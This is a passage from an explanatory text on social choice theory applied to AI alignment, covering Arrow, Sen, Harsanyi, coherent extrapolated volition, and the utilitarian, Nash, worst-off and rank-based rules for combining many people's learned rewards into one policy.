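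Sen's theorem shows that a rule for combining people's rewards must either compare utilities between people or satisfy weaker conditions. Rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 violates the independence condition, because the weight of a person's preference between two options then depends on their best and worst options. Comparing utilities directly would keep independence, but people's choices do not reveal a common scale.

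Asking people for grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible" can also help. Ranking the options by their median grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions, at least when the number of people is odd. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people have very different standards for calling something good, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. So grades work only if people mean the same thing by them, which raises the problem of comparing people again.

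### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi reached a more encouraging result in 1955 by considering lotteries, which assign a probability to each option. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato says a person has von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences if there is a utility function uᵢ such that they prefer one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

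Harsanyi assumed that every individual has preferences of this kind, and that the collective ranking does too. He added a condition called Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective ranking must treat them as equally good. The collective utility u must then have the form that Mongin (1994) gives:

u = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ + b

In other words, it is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

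Ann and Ben's shared choice illustrates the condition. Option X gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, while Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. Suppose another option, H, gives each 0.5. Tossing a fair coin between X and Y also gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between H and the coin toss. The collective ranking must then place H and the coin toss equally, so H's collective value is the average of X's and Y's.

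Pareto indifference is a stronger assumption than it may appear, because it rules out preferring H to the coin toss for the sake of equality. H gives both people something for certain, while the coin toss leaves one person with everything and the other with nothing. Requiring the collective ranking to follow expected utility is also controversial, because it implies that if X and Y are equally good, a coin toss between them is exactly as good as either, even though the toss gives both people a fair chance.

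Accepting these assumptions still leaves the weights open. Pareto indifference alone allows them to be zero or negative, so a machine could maximise Ann's utility minus Ben's. A stronger condition rules this out by requiring the machine to prefer any change that someone prefers and nobody opposes, but every set of positive weights satisfies it. For Ann and Ben, changing the weights can make X, Y or the compromise, Z, the best choice, just as changing the scale of Ben's reward did. Equal weights have no definite meaning until someone fixes that scale, even though they sound fair.

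Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Arrow's and Sen's because it concerns a single fixed list of utilities. It allows the weights to change when people's preferences do. Mongin proved a version that covers many such lists, and argued that at least one of Sen's major objections to the original now has an answer. Greaves defends Harsanyi against the charge that his utilities need not measure well-being by arguing that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own. If she is right, the sum may deserve to be called total well-being, but an engineer would still need the weights. The theorem also requires people to agree on how likely different outcomes are.

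A fair choice may also depend on facts that no profile contains. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a machine can move a little of Peter's money to Paul. Paul wants the transfer and Peter does not. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, Paul would still want it and Peter would still object, so a rule that uses only their rankings must make the same choice in both cases. A rule could distinguish the cases by comparing utilities between people, if money matters more to a poor person, or by taking wealth into account directly.

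### Who counts, and how to learn what they want

Someone must decide whose preferences to include before a profile can exist. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides a designer's choices into standing (whose values to include), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation.

Baum argues that designers cannot leave these questions to the machine, because any process for answering them has to start with some group and some method. A country can vote on who should have the vote, but only people who already have it can take part. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

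Ordinary products also raise the question of standing. Researchers found that a self-driving car's energy use per mile varies by 13% depending on its programming. A car that learns to drive from its occupants gives standing only to them. They may prefer to go fast, while other people have to live with the pollution.

The way a company collects data often determines by accident who has standing. The trips that trained Google Maps came from people who used the app's navigation, so a person without a smartphone had no influence on the rewards. More trips from the same users would not correct this, and the people left out may share needs, for example because they are old or poor. People who supply a lot of data can instead have more influence than others. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce obscenities. Baum blames a vocal minority who interacted with it repeatedly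 and suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better.

Conitzer and colleagues recommend choosing a representative group to give feedback, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies. That would help include people whose behaviour nobody records. But the organisers must first decide which population the group should represent, and some people in that population may not be able to take part.

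For example, about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and children produce plenty of behaviour, but it is often a poor guide to their interests. If a toddler kept reaching for a hot stove, a simple IRL program would infer that the stove has a high reward. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals may need other people to represent them. Leaving children out of the profile may do limited harm if their parents are in it, because parents usually care a great deal about their own children.

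Future people have no such protection and produce no behaviour. They could number in the trillions, vastly outnumbering everyone alive today, and studies typically find that people value the future less than the present. Not everyone thinks future people should have standing. In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin treated it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. An engineer who disagrees could appoint someone to speak for future people, but would have to decide whom to appoint and how much weight future people should get.

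Animals do produce behaviour, and Russell's original proposal for IRL mentioned them. A cow that repeatedly pushes at a gate to reach a field gives some evidence of what it wants. But people supply the features and the model of the cow's mistakes, and they know very little about what it is like to be a cow. Baum points out that robots already manage livestock on some farms. If these robots learned only from farmers, they could continue any mistreatment of the animals or make it worse. Learning from the animals as well might help them find better ways to treat the animals, or even lead them to conclude that they should set the animals free. The decision about whether animals have standing could therefore affect them far more than the choice between two voting rules.

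Choosing IRL means choosing to measure people's values by what they do rather than what they say. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will also go fast, while one that follows her stated views on how it should drive will save energy. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the similar example of a smart pantry whose owner eats Doritos whenever they are available but might prefer to eat something healthier. A more sophisticated model could treat the snacking as a mistake, but someone has to specify what counts as a mistake.

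The way people's values are measured can greatly change the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated annual rates ran from −6%, which makes the future more valuable than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Some of this range came from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from the methods. Two engineers who studied the same people in different ways could therefore build one machine that prioritizes the future and another that prioritizes the present.

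### A separate model for each person

In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports Stuart Russell's reply to the objection that people have no single set of values to give a machine. Russell says nobody he knows in the field thinks there is one. He proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer. This could mean billions of separate models, which he considers realistic because Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles in 2019.

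A simple utilitarian machine would then maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. It would follow Chinese people's preferences when an action affected only them, and Americans' preferences when it affected only Americans. Russell accepts that when an action affects both groups and their preferences conflict, trade-offs are necessary, whether an AI system, the United Nations or God makes the choice.

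Russell's reply that a machine can model each person's preferences separately is a good answer to anyone who thinks alignment means writing one culture's values into a machine. But he accepts that IRL returns a profile, with one set of preferences per person, that people's preferences conflict, and that the machine needs a rule for combining them. He proposes adding them up, a rule that comes from utilitarian ethics rather than from the billions of models. Human institutions face the same trade-offs, as Russell says, and a machine that acts for many people cannot avoid them either.

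Besides a common scale, the sum needs a rule for handling preferences that most people find repugnant. Suppose a thousand people would each gain 0.01 from watching a stranger suffer a loss of 5. Their total gain of 10 exceeds the stranger's loss, so the sum favours the suffering. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell suggests giving sadism, pride and envy zero weight. Few people would object to this for sadism, at least, but IRL cannot make the decision, because it can learn cruel preferences as accurately as kind ones.

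Russell's slides also list the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much more from everything than other people do that maximising the sum of utilities would mean giving it everything they have. An engineer could prevent that by limiting how much anyone's utility counts, but the limit would be another ethical choice.

Russell's proposal avoids imposing a single way of life and narrows the remaining problem to the questions of how to put different people's preferences on a common scale, whose preferences count, and which preferences to exclude. In *Human-Compatible AI*, he answers one of these by saying that a person's right to life should override someone else's religious belief that requires killing that person. Most people would agree, but this moral limit on what preferences can justify does not follow from adding preferences up.

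### Serving each person separately

Personalisation can sometimes avoid the need to choose one action for many people who want incompatible things. If each user has their own assistant, one can recommend quiet roads to Ann while another sends Ben along the motorway. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who cannot agree on where to have dinner and go to different restaurants. For music, routes and the tone of a chatbot, there may be no need to aggregate people's preferences.

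But many decisions, such as where to build a road, do not split up this way. Conitzer and colleagues note that a national government may want to use one AI system that affects all its citizens. Separate assistants also act in a shared world. If every car follows its own passenger's taste for speed, the passengers together determine how much pollution everyone breathes. Assistants pursuing their users' different goals may even come into conflict.

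People also care about what other people's machines do. The Stanford chapter calls such preferences "nosy", though some are reasonable, like not wanting a chatbot to give a neighbour bomb-making instructions. Serving each user separately ignores these preferences, so a developer has to decide which to respect.

In 1970, Sen proved that even modest aims can be incompatible when people have nosy preferences, meaning preferences about other people's private choices. His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a controversial book.

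| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each of them may decide whether to read the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. This completes a cycle, so no choice respects each person's freedom and follows the preference they share.

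Most people would probably let Lewd read the book and ignore each person's preferences about what the other reads. That is sensible, and a personal assistant could do the same. But it puts liberty ahead of a unanimous preference, and that priority doesn't follow from the two rankings.

Personalisation therefore makes the problem smaller by reducing the number of shared decisions. Those that remain include decisions about laws, infrastructure, pollution and the safety of AI systems, where the stakes are often higher than in choosing a route. Somebody also has to draw the line between private and shared decisions, and people disagree about where it should be.

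### Learning how people settle conflicts

Another objection is that behaviour reveals more than what people want for themselves. People queue, take turns, split bills and accept the results of votes they lose. If a learner could infer from such behaviour how people think groups should settle conflicts, the data would help to determine the rule after all.

In the earlier minibus example, eight passengers want to pass obstacles on the left and two on the right. If a human driver goes left 40 times and right 10 times over 50 trips, and all the passengers seem content, this suggests that they favour taking turns in proportion to their numbers. Maximising the sum of their rewards would require a machine that replaced the driver to go left every time, but the machine would have a better reason to continue the driver's practice.

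The objection works well when people agree on a procedure. If everyone at a clinic expects to be seen in order of arrival, a scheduling program can follow that order without solving a deep ethical problem. But following a procedure is only weak evidence that someone approves of it. The two passengers may accept one trip in five because there is no other bus. Before women could vote, most women obeyed laws they had no part in making, and a learner that treated obedience as consent would have inferred that they were satisfied.

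People also disagree about procedures, often because they can see who would win under each one. In the earlier example with 23 voters, the Borda count selected C, instant runoff selected A and ranked pairs selected B. Voters who cared only about the result would rank the three rules by the options those rules selected. The four voters whose ranking is A, B, C would therefore rank instant runoff first, ranked pairs second and the Borda count third. The other voters' rankings would carry over in the same way, so choosing a rule can raise the same disagreement as choosing an option.

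The rankings of the rules now have the same pattern as the rankings of the options. If the voters use the Borda count to choose a rule, the Borda count wins, and the same is true of instant runoff and ranked pairs. Asking the voters which rule they prefer therefore does not help the engineer choose one.

This is an extreme case, since many people will support a fair procedure even when it goes against them. Learning people's views about procedure could usefully rule out methods that nearly everyone finds unfair. But when those views conflict, the machine needs a rule for combining them and a decision about whose to include. It could also hand the matter to a council or hold a vote, which may often be wisest. The council would then settle the conflict by its own rules, and the engineer would have to decide which council has that authority.

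### Whether reflection would end the disagreement

Some conflicts come from factual mistakes. The van drivers who avoid the left because of a branch would stop disagreeing with other drivers if they knew that the council had already cut it down. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) bases a proposal for a superintelligent machine on this idea.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The full proposal extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The machine would act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

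Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version, in which the machine acts only to the extent that most existing people would predictably want the same things. For instance, nearly everyone might want the machine not to turn them into paperclips. Where people's extrapolated wishes differ, the machine should keep options open. Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to steer people into a particular future. If the predictions became too chaotic, an early version of the machine would call a programmer or shut down.

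This challenges the premise that people would still want incompatible things after enough thought. How far disagreement would shrink is an open question. Reflection would probably remove many factual errors and some cruelty that people would regret, but it can also produce new disagreements. Baum mentions the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that people should stop having children. A commenter on the online essay *CEV* argues that agreement gets harder the further one extrapolates, because people differ widely in who they wish they were. The commenter suggests first finding out what humanity agrees on and then extrapolating, which might give a different result.

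Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that everyone who reflected long enough would arrive at the same moral theory. He also sees a real possibility that 80% of people would turn out selfish and vote to exclude the other 20%. He decides against adding a bill of rights to prevent this because he expects he would get some of the rights wrong. He instead suggests a "Last Judge" as a safeguard, a person who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the machine off.

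The proposal also needs a way to measure agreement. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If the machine adds up the strengths of people's preferences, the smaller group wins when its members' preferences are more than six times as strong on average. The machine would have to compare strengths between people, so its test for agreement is itself an aggregation rule. Keeping options open can also favour one side. If people still disagreed about a new road after reflection and the machine therefore left the land alone, the road's opponents would get what they wanted for as long as it waited.

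Whose values count is also a choice. The extrapolation starts from the people alive today, who could then decide whether to include chimpanzees. Yudkowsky rejects starting with a separate extrapolation for each person, partly because of infants. A six-month-old's wishes might not include growing into an adult, and following them could lead to an outcome for the child that its parents would find horrifying. He also worries that a system built on individual wishes would permanently fix the rules between individuals, whereas a collective system could later become an individual one. He accepts that the programmers' starting point could have a huge effect, and that giving the decision to humanity "is still a decision".

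If reflection did bring people to agree, they would not need a contested aggregation rule wherever they agreed, which makes this potentially the most powerful of the four objections. But even if they agreed on everything, IRL alone would not have solved the problem. The machine would also need a detailed model of how each person thinks and a definition of better thinking, and both go well beyond a reward function that explains the person's current behavior.

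## Rules for combining many people's rewards into one policy

Suppose Ann and Ben share a machine, their rewards are already on a common scale, and the machine has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Sum | Lower value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| R | 0.72 | 0.38 | 1.10 | 0.38 | 0.274 |

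The utilitarian rule maximises the sum and selects P. The worst-off (egalitarian) rule maximises the lower value and selects Q. The Nash rule maximises the product and selects R. All three policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for someone and worse for no one, so requiring Pareto-optimality does not narrow the choice.

### The idea behind each rule

A utilitarian counts a unit of benefit equally whoever gets it. Moving from R to P takes 0.23 from Ben and gives Ann 0.28, so a utilitarian would make the move. The usual objection is that adding up benefits ignores how they are distributed. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that, by this measure, a world where half the population has a welfare of 1 and half has 0 is no worse than one where everybody has 0.5.

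The worst-off rule draws on John Rawls's idea that we should judge a society by the position of its least advantaged members. It protects Ben but gives him absolute priority, so it would still select Q if R gave Ann 1,000 instead of 0.72.

The Nash rule, named after John Nash, a mathematician who studied bargaining, weighs percentage changes. Moving from P to R lowers Ann's value by 28% and multiplies Ben's by 2.5, so the product of their values rises. Moving from R to Q would lower Ann's value by another 31%. Ben's would have to rise by 44% to offset that, but it would rise by only 32%.

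Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, place all three rules in one family. For M people with positive values v₁ to v_M, the family scores a policy by

W = ((1/M) Σₘ vₘ^α)^(1/α)

When α = 1, this is the average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. As α approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks them in the same order as the product. As α approaches minus infinity, it approaches the lowest value. In the example, P wins when α is above about 0.84, Q wins when α is below about −0.9, and R wins in between.

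The rules also choose different policies when a machine can vary what it does from trip to trip. In the minibus example, eight passengers want to go left and two want to go right. Suppose each values the preferred side at 1 and the other at 0. If the bus goes left with probability p, each of the eight has an expected reward of p and each of the two has 1 − p. The sum is highest at p = 1, so the bus always goes left. The worst-off rule gives p = 0.5. The product, p⁸(1 − p)², is highest at p = 0.8, which matches the human driver who went left on 40 trips out of 50.

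*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines a kind of fairness that leads to the same split without measuring how much anyone benefits. The definition depends only on how often each person's favourite option is chosen, and requires that no group could make its members' favourites more likely by allocating its proportional share of the probability itself. But a third route that all ten passengers rated at 0.9 would get no credit, because it is nobody's favourite.

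### Changing the scale and the zero point

The common scale in the example was an assumption, and the rules depend on it in different ways. Here are the policies they select if the learner doubles all of Ben's values, or adds 1 to each of them:

| Ben's values | Utilitarian | Worst-off | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | P | Q | R |
| Doubled | Q | R | R |
| Raised by 1 | P | P | P |

Zhong and colleagues explain that, within this family of rules, only the Nash rule is unaffected when one person's reward scale changes, and only the utilitarian rule when one person's zero point moves. The worst-off rule requires both the scale and the zero point to be correct.

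The Nash rule is attractive for inferred rewards because it doesn't depend on their scale, but it does depend on their zero point, which is just as arbitrary. A bargaining version of the rule sets the zero at a real outcome, such as what happens if the machine stays switched off, and multiplies people's gains over that fallback. Changing the scale or zero of anyone's reward then doesn't change the ranking of policies. This doesn't contradict Sen's theorem, because the ranking of two policies depends on the fallback, a third outcome, and Arrow's independence condition forbids such dependence.

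The fallback can decide the result, though. If Ann would get 0 without the machine and Ben 0.3, P is ruled out because it leaves Ben worse off, and Q wins with a product of 0.10 against 0.06 for R. If Ben's fallback is −1, P wins. Ben therefore gets a worse policy when his fallback is worse, which is when he most needs the machine's help. This may predict well how two people would bargain, but it is a strange way to decide what is fair.

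*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* notes that one person with zero welfare makes both the product and the minimum zero, whatever everyone else gets. If someone gets nothing under every policy, both rules score all the policies equally. One fix for the worst-off rule is to break ties by comparing the welfare of the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

### Turning policies into points

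Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia's policy aggregation uses only each person's ranking of policies, so it does not need to put people's rewards on a common scale. In principle, a computer could rank every policy for each person and hold an ordinary vote, but there are far too many policies to list. With 243 states and six actions, there are 6²⁴³ deterministic policies alone.

Alamdari and colleagues therefore represent each policy by how the machine spends its time. For every state s and action a, the occupancy d(s, a) is the share of time the machine spends taking that action in that state. The shares add up to 1, and in the long run the machine has to enter each state as often as it leaves. These conditions are linear, so the possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided solid that usually has many dimensions. A person's return is linear too:

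J(π) = Σ d(s, a) R(s, a)

(The same representation is useful for rules that do compare people. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) shows how to compute optimal policies for several welfare criteria by convex optimisation over occupancies.)

A person's rank for a policy is then the fraction of the polytope's volume made up of policies that the person likes no better than that one. Suppose a café's speaker divides its time among jazz, folk and rock. Ann hates jazz, Ben hates folk, Cal hates rock, and each is equally happy with the other two. A policy is three shares of time that add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle. If the speaker plays each kind of music a third of the time, the policies Ann likes no better are those with at least a third jazz. They form a smaller triangle with sides two thirds as long and 4/9 of the area, so Ann's rank for equal shares is 4/9, or about 44%. Her rank would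 be the same if she hated jazz ten times as much.

### Vetoes, quantiles and votes

Alamdari and colleagues use ranks measured by volume to adapt rules from ordinary elections. One is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. It is based on the principle that any x% of the people can veto x% of the options. In this setting, a group can block a policy if its members all prefer the same set of other policies, and that set's share of the polytope's volume exceeds 100% minus the group's share of the population. For example, a group of 60% can block a policy if its members all prefer a set of policies that fills slightly more than 40% of the volume. The core consists of the policies that no group can block.

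One way to find such a policy is for people to take turns removing the part of the polytope they like least. Each removes slightly less than an equal share of the original volume, so some policies always remain. In the café, Ann goes first and removes every policy with more than about 42% jazz. Ben then removes those with more than about 39% folk. Cal removes nearly all the rest, keeping only the policies with the least rock, and the speaker ends up playing rock 18% of the time. A policy that gives each genre equal time is also in the core, but the procedure does not find it here because going last is an advantage. Choosing the order at random would at least give everyone the same chance of going last.

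The veto core protects minorities much more than a majority vote does. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a range of cores between Moulin's and one based only on people's first choices, which gives majorities more power. An engineer can choose a core from this range to adjust how much protection minorities get.

Quantile fairness resembles the worst-off rule but compares ranks instead of rewards. A policy is q-quantile fair if every person ranks it above at least a fraction q of all possible policies, measured by volume. Alamdari and colleagues proved that a policy with q of at least 1/e, or about 37%, exists for any number of people with any rewards. The proof uses Branko Grünbaum's 1960 result that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Each person's reward defines such a cut through the space of policies, with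 the policies they rank lower on one side, so the policy at the centre meets the guarantee for everybody.

No higher guarantee is possible in general. In the café, any departure from equal shares plays somebody's hated music more than a third of the time, so 44% is the most that all three people can get. As the number of people and kinds of music grows, this limit falls towards 37%. (The example in the paper has people who each like one action instead of disliking one. Under the paper's own definition, equal shares would then beat 56% of policies for three people, so the dislikes are needed to reach the limit.)

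The central policy is a poor choice in practice because it ignores what people want. The algorithm instead searches for the highest q that some policy can achieve for everyone, checking each candidate value with a linear program. If several policies achieve it, the algorithm picks the one with the highest sum of returns. This guarantees a Pareto-optimal result, but the final choice again requires putting everyone's returns on a common scale.

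Approval voting is harder to compute. Each person approves of the policies they rank above a given share of all policies, measured by volume, such as 90%, and the policy with the most approvals wins. When this threshold is below 1/e, some policy always has everyone's approval and is easy to find. Alamdari and colleagues proved that finding the winner is NP-hard when the threshold is above 7/8, so no algorithm is fast on every case unless P = NP. At a threshold of 100%, people approve only of their favourites. If each state of the world forces the machine to side with one of two people, then giving as many people as possible their favourite policy means finding the largest group in which no two people conflict, which is known to be a hard problem. With 10,000 people, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than about a hundredth of the best possible number of approvals, unless P = NP.

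The Borda count scores each policy by adding up the ranks people give it. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding the policy with the highest score is also NP-hard, but have not proved it. They proved that a q-quantile fair policy has at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda score, because each person contributes at least q to its score and nobody can contribute more than 1 to any policy's score.

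### Inspecting five warehouses

Hardness results describe the worst case, and standard optimisation software solved the researchers' test problems in under ten minutes per rule. The test problems were simulations in which a machine could inspect at most one of five warehouses at a time. An uninspected warehouse tended to go from normal to risky and then have an incident. Each simulated person cared about some of the warehouses, and a random factor made some people's penalties for incidents much larger than others'.

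Alamdari and colleagues rescaled each person's return to run from 0 to 1 before scoring the results. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning that everyone does equally well. The Nash score is the geometric mean of people's returns, so higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
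| Worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, 80% threshold | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, 90% threshold | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

In the test with five people, each cared about a different warehouse, and the utilitarian and worst-off rules did badly. Those two rules used rewards that included the random scaling factors, while the scores removed them, so the experiment shows how much damage an arbitrary scale can do. If the factors had reflected how much each person stood to lose, the utilitarian rule would have been right to respond to them, and the rules based on ranks would have ignored something important. A fairer comparison would have included the utilitarian rule applied to normalised rewards, which was not among the six rules tested.

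### What counts as an option

Policy aggregation assumes that IRL has recovered each person's reward accurately, as Alamdari and colleagues say in a footnote. This includes the person's second choices, which their behaviour may not reveal even when it is consistent. Suppose Ann values X at 1 and Y at 0, and the machine can divide its time among X, Y and Z. If she values Z at 0.6, she ranks spending all the time on Z above 60% of the possible divisions, by volume. If she values Z at 0.1, that falls to 10%.

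The volume also depends on how the engineer describes the options. Suppose the café's software lists classic rock and indie rock as separate actions, and Cal hates both. The polytope now has four corners, and policies with a lot of rock take up more of it. Equal time for jazz, folk and rock now ranks above 74% of the volume for Cal but only 30% for Ann and Ben. To even out the ranks, quantile fairness raises rock's share of the time from 33% to 53%. Splitting rock into two actions therefore makes Cal hear more of the music he hates.

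*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit. There are infinitely many possible written statements, so the paper adapts the veto core by having a language model draft statements at random. A group's veto then covers a share of what the model would draft. If 99% of the drafts are neutral summaries and 1% insult a minority, even a small minority can veto the insults.

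A rule that ignores near-duplicates would do worse here. The Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements from people's written opinions, uses the Schulze rule, which treats identical options as one. Chooi and colleagues point out that if voters saw 99 neutral drafts as interchangeable, a single insulting draft would win with only a slight majority in its favour. Counting every version separately therefore protects the minority in this case, although it harms Cal in the café. Chooi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of drafts must be one that voters can broadly accept, so the rule requires some prior agreement to work.

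Their method needs only a sample of draft statements and voters. In tests where ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the preferences of imaginary people, the method reliably found statements close to the core, while the Schulze rule and plurality voting sometimes chose statements that large groups would have vetoed.

### People who expect different things

The rules so far assume that everyone agrees about how the world works. Critch and Russell showed that Harsanyi's weighted sum fails when people hold different beliefs. In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

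If the robot splits the cake equally, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Given their own beliefs, both prefer the second policy, which is effectively a bet on the cake's color.

No fixed weights produce that bet. Suppose Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it equally scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the colour, the robot therefore gives the cake to Bob if r is below one third, splits it if r is between one third and two thirds, and gives it to Alice if r is above two thirds. If r is exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the robot could choose between them by colour, but one person would still expect at most 20.

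Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal policy has to judge each action by each person's own beliefs and adjust the weights as observations arrive:

weight of person j ∝ wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations)

Here wⱼ is person j's starting weight, and Pⱼ is the probability that person j gave in advance to what the robot has now seen, given its actions. If the starting weights are equal, seeing a red cake changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Alice's weight is then above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would split the cake. This makes sense because a bet would be worth only 18 to each of them. When people share the same beliefs, the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

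The formula is the same as the one for updating beliefs about an unknown passenger, but the numbers here are again how much each person counts. The changes compound. After ten observations in a row to which Alice gave a probability of 0.6 and Bob gave 0.5, Alice's weight relative to Bob's has grown about sixfold.

The best argument that this is fair is that both people consent to the policy because they prefer it before they see the cake, just as two people may freely bet on a football match. Critch and Russell hope that such bargains would make sharing an AI system more attractive than owning separate ones, and so help rival nations avoid a race to build them.

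But Alice and Bob can't both be right. Whatever the true chance of red, their expected values from the bet add up to 30, while an equal split is worth 40 in total. They both prefer the bet only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. Critch and Russell assume that each knows what the other believes and still disagrees, which rules out cases where a short conversation would have changed someone's mind. This assumption is demanding even for two people, and it is unrealistic for millions.

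Losing a bet about cake is also different from losing influence over a machine that makes many decisions. The van drivers avoid the left because they don't know that the council cut down a branch. If they were 90% sure that it was still there and the other drivers were only 10% sure, seeing the clear road would cut the van drivers' weight to a ninth of the others'. They would then count for less in every later decision, even those unrelated to branches. People often hold false beliefs because they had less schooling or worse information, which is hardly a reason to give their interests less weight. An engineer could prevent this by keeping the weights fixed, but then everyone, judging by their own beliefs, might prefer a different policy to the one chosen.

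### Learning the rewards and stating the rule

Other researchers have kept the welfare functions and worked on learning the rewards that go into them. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used expectation-maximisation to sort people's comparisons into several reward models, then trained a language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing objectives in this way can make training unstable, and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of computation.

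Zhong and colleagues assume that the data record which party, a person or a group, made each comparison. They fit all the parties' rewards together, assuming that each is a mixture of a few shared components, so each party's answers also help estimate the others' rewards. They then choose the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards that still fit the data, which guards against choosing a policy only because its welfare was overestimated. Their error bound shrinks at the same rate for the utilitarian, Nash and worst-off rules, so none of the three has a clear statistical advantage.

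In one of their examples, one group values options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and another group of equal size values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly for every pair, so a single reward learned from them can't identify B as the compromise. With a separate reward for each group, the Nash and worst-off rules select B. The utilitarian rule still has a three-way tie, so learning separate rewards helps here only if the rule considers how benefits are distributed.

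The choice of zero point matters here as well. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant to make every reward positive, and they note that different constants can lead to different policies. In the example with Ann and Ben, adding 3 to both people's values changes the Nash rule's choice from R to P. A large constant makes everyone's percentage changes small, so the product ranks policies almost as the sum does. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, set the zero by assuming that a known baseline policy has the same average reward on every objective, which is itself a comparison across objectives. Their main contribution is to replace the maximisation of a nonlinear welfare function with a series of weighted-sum problems, each of which existing methods can solve with little computation.

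Zhong and colleagues tested their method on 24 simulated parties in three clusters. Half of the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the other half. At every sample size, the method came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than separate or pooled fits did. The separate fits improved with more data, but the pooled fits levelled off well short of the best policy, even when each party had equal influence on them. For preferences that don't fit any reward, such as a cycle, the researchers look for a lottery that no other option beats on average, much as Nash learning from human feedback does. If Ann, Ben and Cal's town used such a lottery for its empty plot, it would build the park, the library or the car park with a probability of one third each.

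*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies welfare functions to writing a group statement, one word or part of a word at a time. A language model stands in for each person, and a statement's value to that person is the probability that their model would write it. Blair and Larson showed that a lottery over statements that maximises the Nash product is in the core, so no group could use its proportional share of the probability to do better for its members. In a small simulation, groups could do better in this way than under the utilitarian choice. For choosing a single statement, a search based on the worst-off rule found statements that scored higher under the least satisfied person's model than those from the Habermas Machine. These scores come from models, however, and a statement that someone would probably write is not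 always the one they would most want the group to adopt.

The rule used to score a test matters as much as the rule used to train a policy, because an average can hide a user who is badly served. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which trains a separate policy for each user, reports utilitarian, Nash and worst-off scores for groups of 12 and 100 simulated or recorded preferences. Most of the competing methods left at least one user with almost no satisfaction.

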